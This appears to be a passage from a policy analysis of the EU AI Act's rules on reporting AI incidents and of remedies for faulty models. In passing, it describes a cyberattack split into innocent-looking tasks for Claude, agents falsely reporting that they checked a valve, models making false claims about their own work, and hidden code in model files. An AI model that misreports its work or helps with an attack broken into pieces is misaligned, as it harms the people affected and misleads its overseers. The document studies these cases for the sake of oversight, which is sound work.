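It is less clear when Article 73 takes effect. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Those duties are in Chapter III of the Act, but Article 73 is not, so the postponement may not cover it. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists incident reporting as in force since 2 August 2026, whereas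 Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that obligations for these systems in general start in December 2027. If reporting has already begun, providers must start reporting incidents more than a year before they have to keep the logs and technical documents that a good report would draw on.

The European Commission's guidance is also unsettled. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission doesn't appear to have published one by early December.

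### Incidents with several causes

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft is written for incidents involving a single system and a single event. They point to pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and pushed prices up without explicit coordination. They also cite a cyberattack in which a state-linked group split its work into small, innocent-looking tasks for Claude, none of which would clearly have been reportable on its own.

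The draft is somewhat broader than this suggests, since it accepts indirect causes and covers large-scale breaches of fundamental rights. But its test of causation fits groups of agents badly. A malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. Suppose three agents each falsely tell a factory that they have checked a valve, and the factory opens it and has an accident. If any one of the reports would have been enough for the factory to open the valve, the accident would still have happened with one fewer report. Assessed separately, none of the three malfunctions counts as a cause. The final guidance could solve this by telling providers to assess connected malfunctions together.

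Harm can also build up from events that are each too small to report. The Code lets providers group similar incidents, which helps once one of them is serious, but does little when a thousand minor losses are spread across the customers of B, C and D. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also want users, researchers and whistleblowers to be able to report incidents. That would help in these cases, because the people affected may notice a pattern that no single provider can see.

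The summer's incidents are the first real test of the rules. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where the EU was affected and what they have changed. In an open letter to the European Council, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge EU leaders to ensure the rules are fully enforced, including through fines and removal from the market.

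Security flaws are subject to stricter rules. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026. This requirement could cover a product containing a model file with hidden code. It probably wouldn't cover a model that makes false claims about its own work, unless an attacker were using that behaviour to break in.

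### Choosing a remedy

Restricting a model is usually the fastest remedy. Within hours, B's developer could stop B from handling safety checks and let customers keep using it for other work while the developer looks for the cause. The developer must control how the model is used, so this works for a hosted service but not for copies that people run themselves.

Retraining can remove the fault itself, but Google DeepMind's experiments with hereditary traits showed that filtering the suspect examples out of the data may not be enough. A better plan is to return to the last clean checkpoint, replace the suspect answers with ones from a different teacher, and retest the result on prompts that were not used in the repair. The new teacher needs testing too, since it may pass on faults of its own.

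Withdrawal is the surest remedy for a closed model and the most disruptive. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that AI systems contain undeclared dependencies, such as an adapter that works only with one base model or a program that expects answers in one format. If a hospital had to switch from B to an older model overnight, its software might no longer work properly. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping an earlier, tested version available. They should also keep a copy of the withdrawn model for investigators, who may need it to test whether C and D have the same fault.

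Nobody can recall open weights. Hugging Face could remove B's page and cloud companies could stop hosting B, but private copies would keep working. Software that loads models could block B by its hash, but not a compressed or slightly altered copy. Most of the useful work on an open model therefore has to happen before release, and the notice afterwards has to persuade people to switch.

A broad recall could remove many harmless models. Suppose B has 400 derivatives and 10% of them have the fault. Withdrawing them all would remove 40 faulty models and 360 sound ones. Now suppose a test detects 90% of faulty models and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. Withdrawing only the models that fail would remove 36 faulty models and 18 sound ones, leaving 4 faulty ones in use. This selective withdrawal is clearly better if the fault is just an annoying verbal habit. If the fault could kill someone, a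 regulator might reasonably restrict all 400 at once and lift the restriction on each model as it passes the test.

Some developers won't answer a notice, and others will have abandoned their models years ago. Once the deadline passes, the host could label such a model as untested for the fault and stop recommending it. The label would not mean that the model is faulty, and the developer could have the label removed by running the test.
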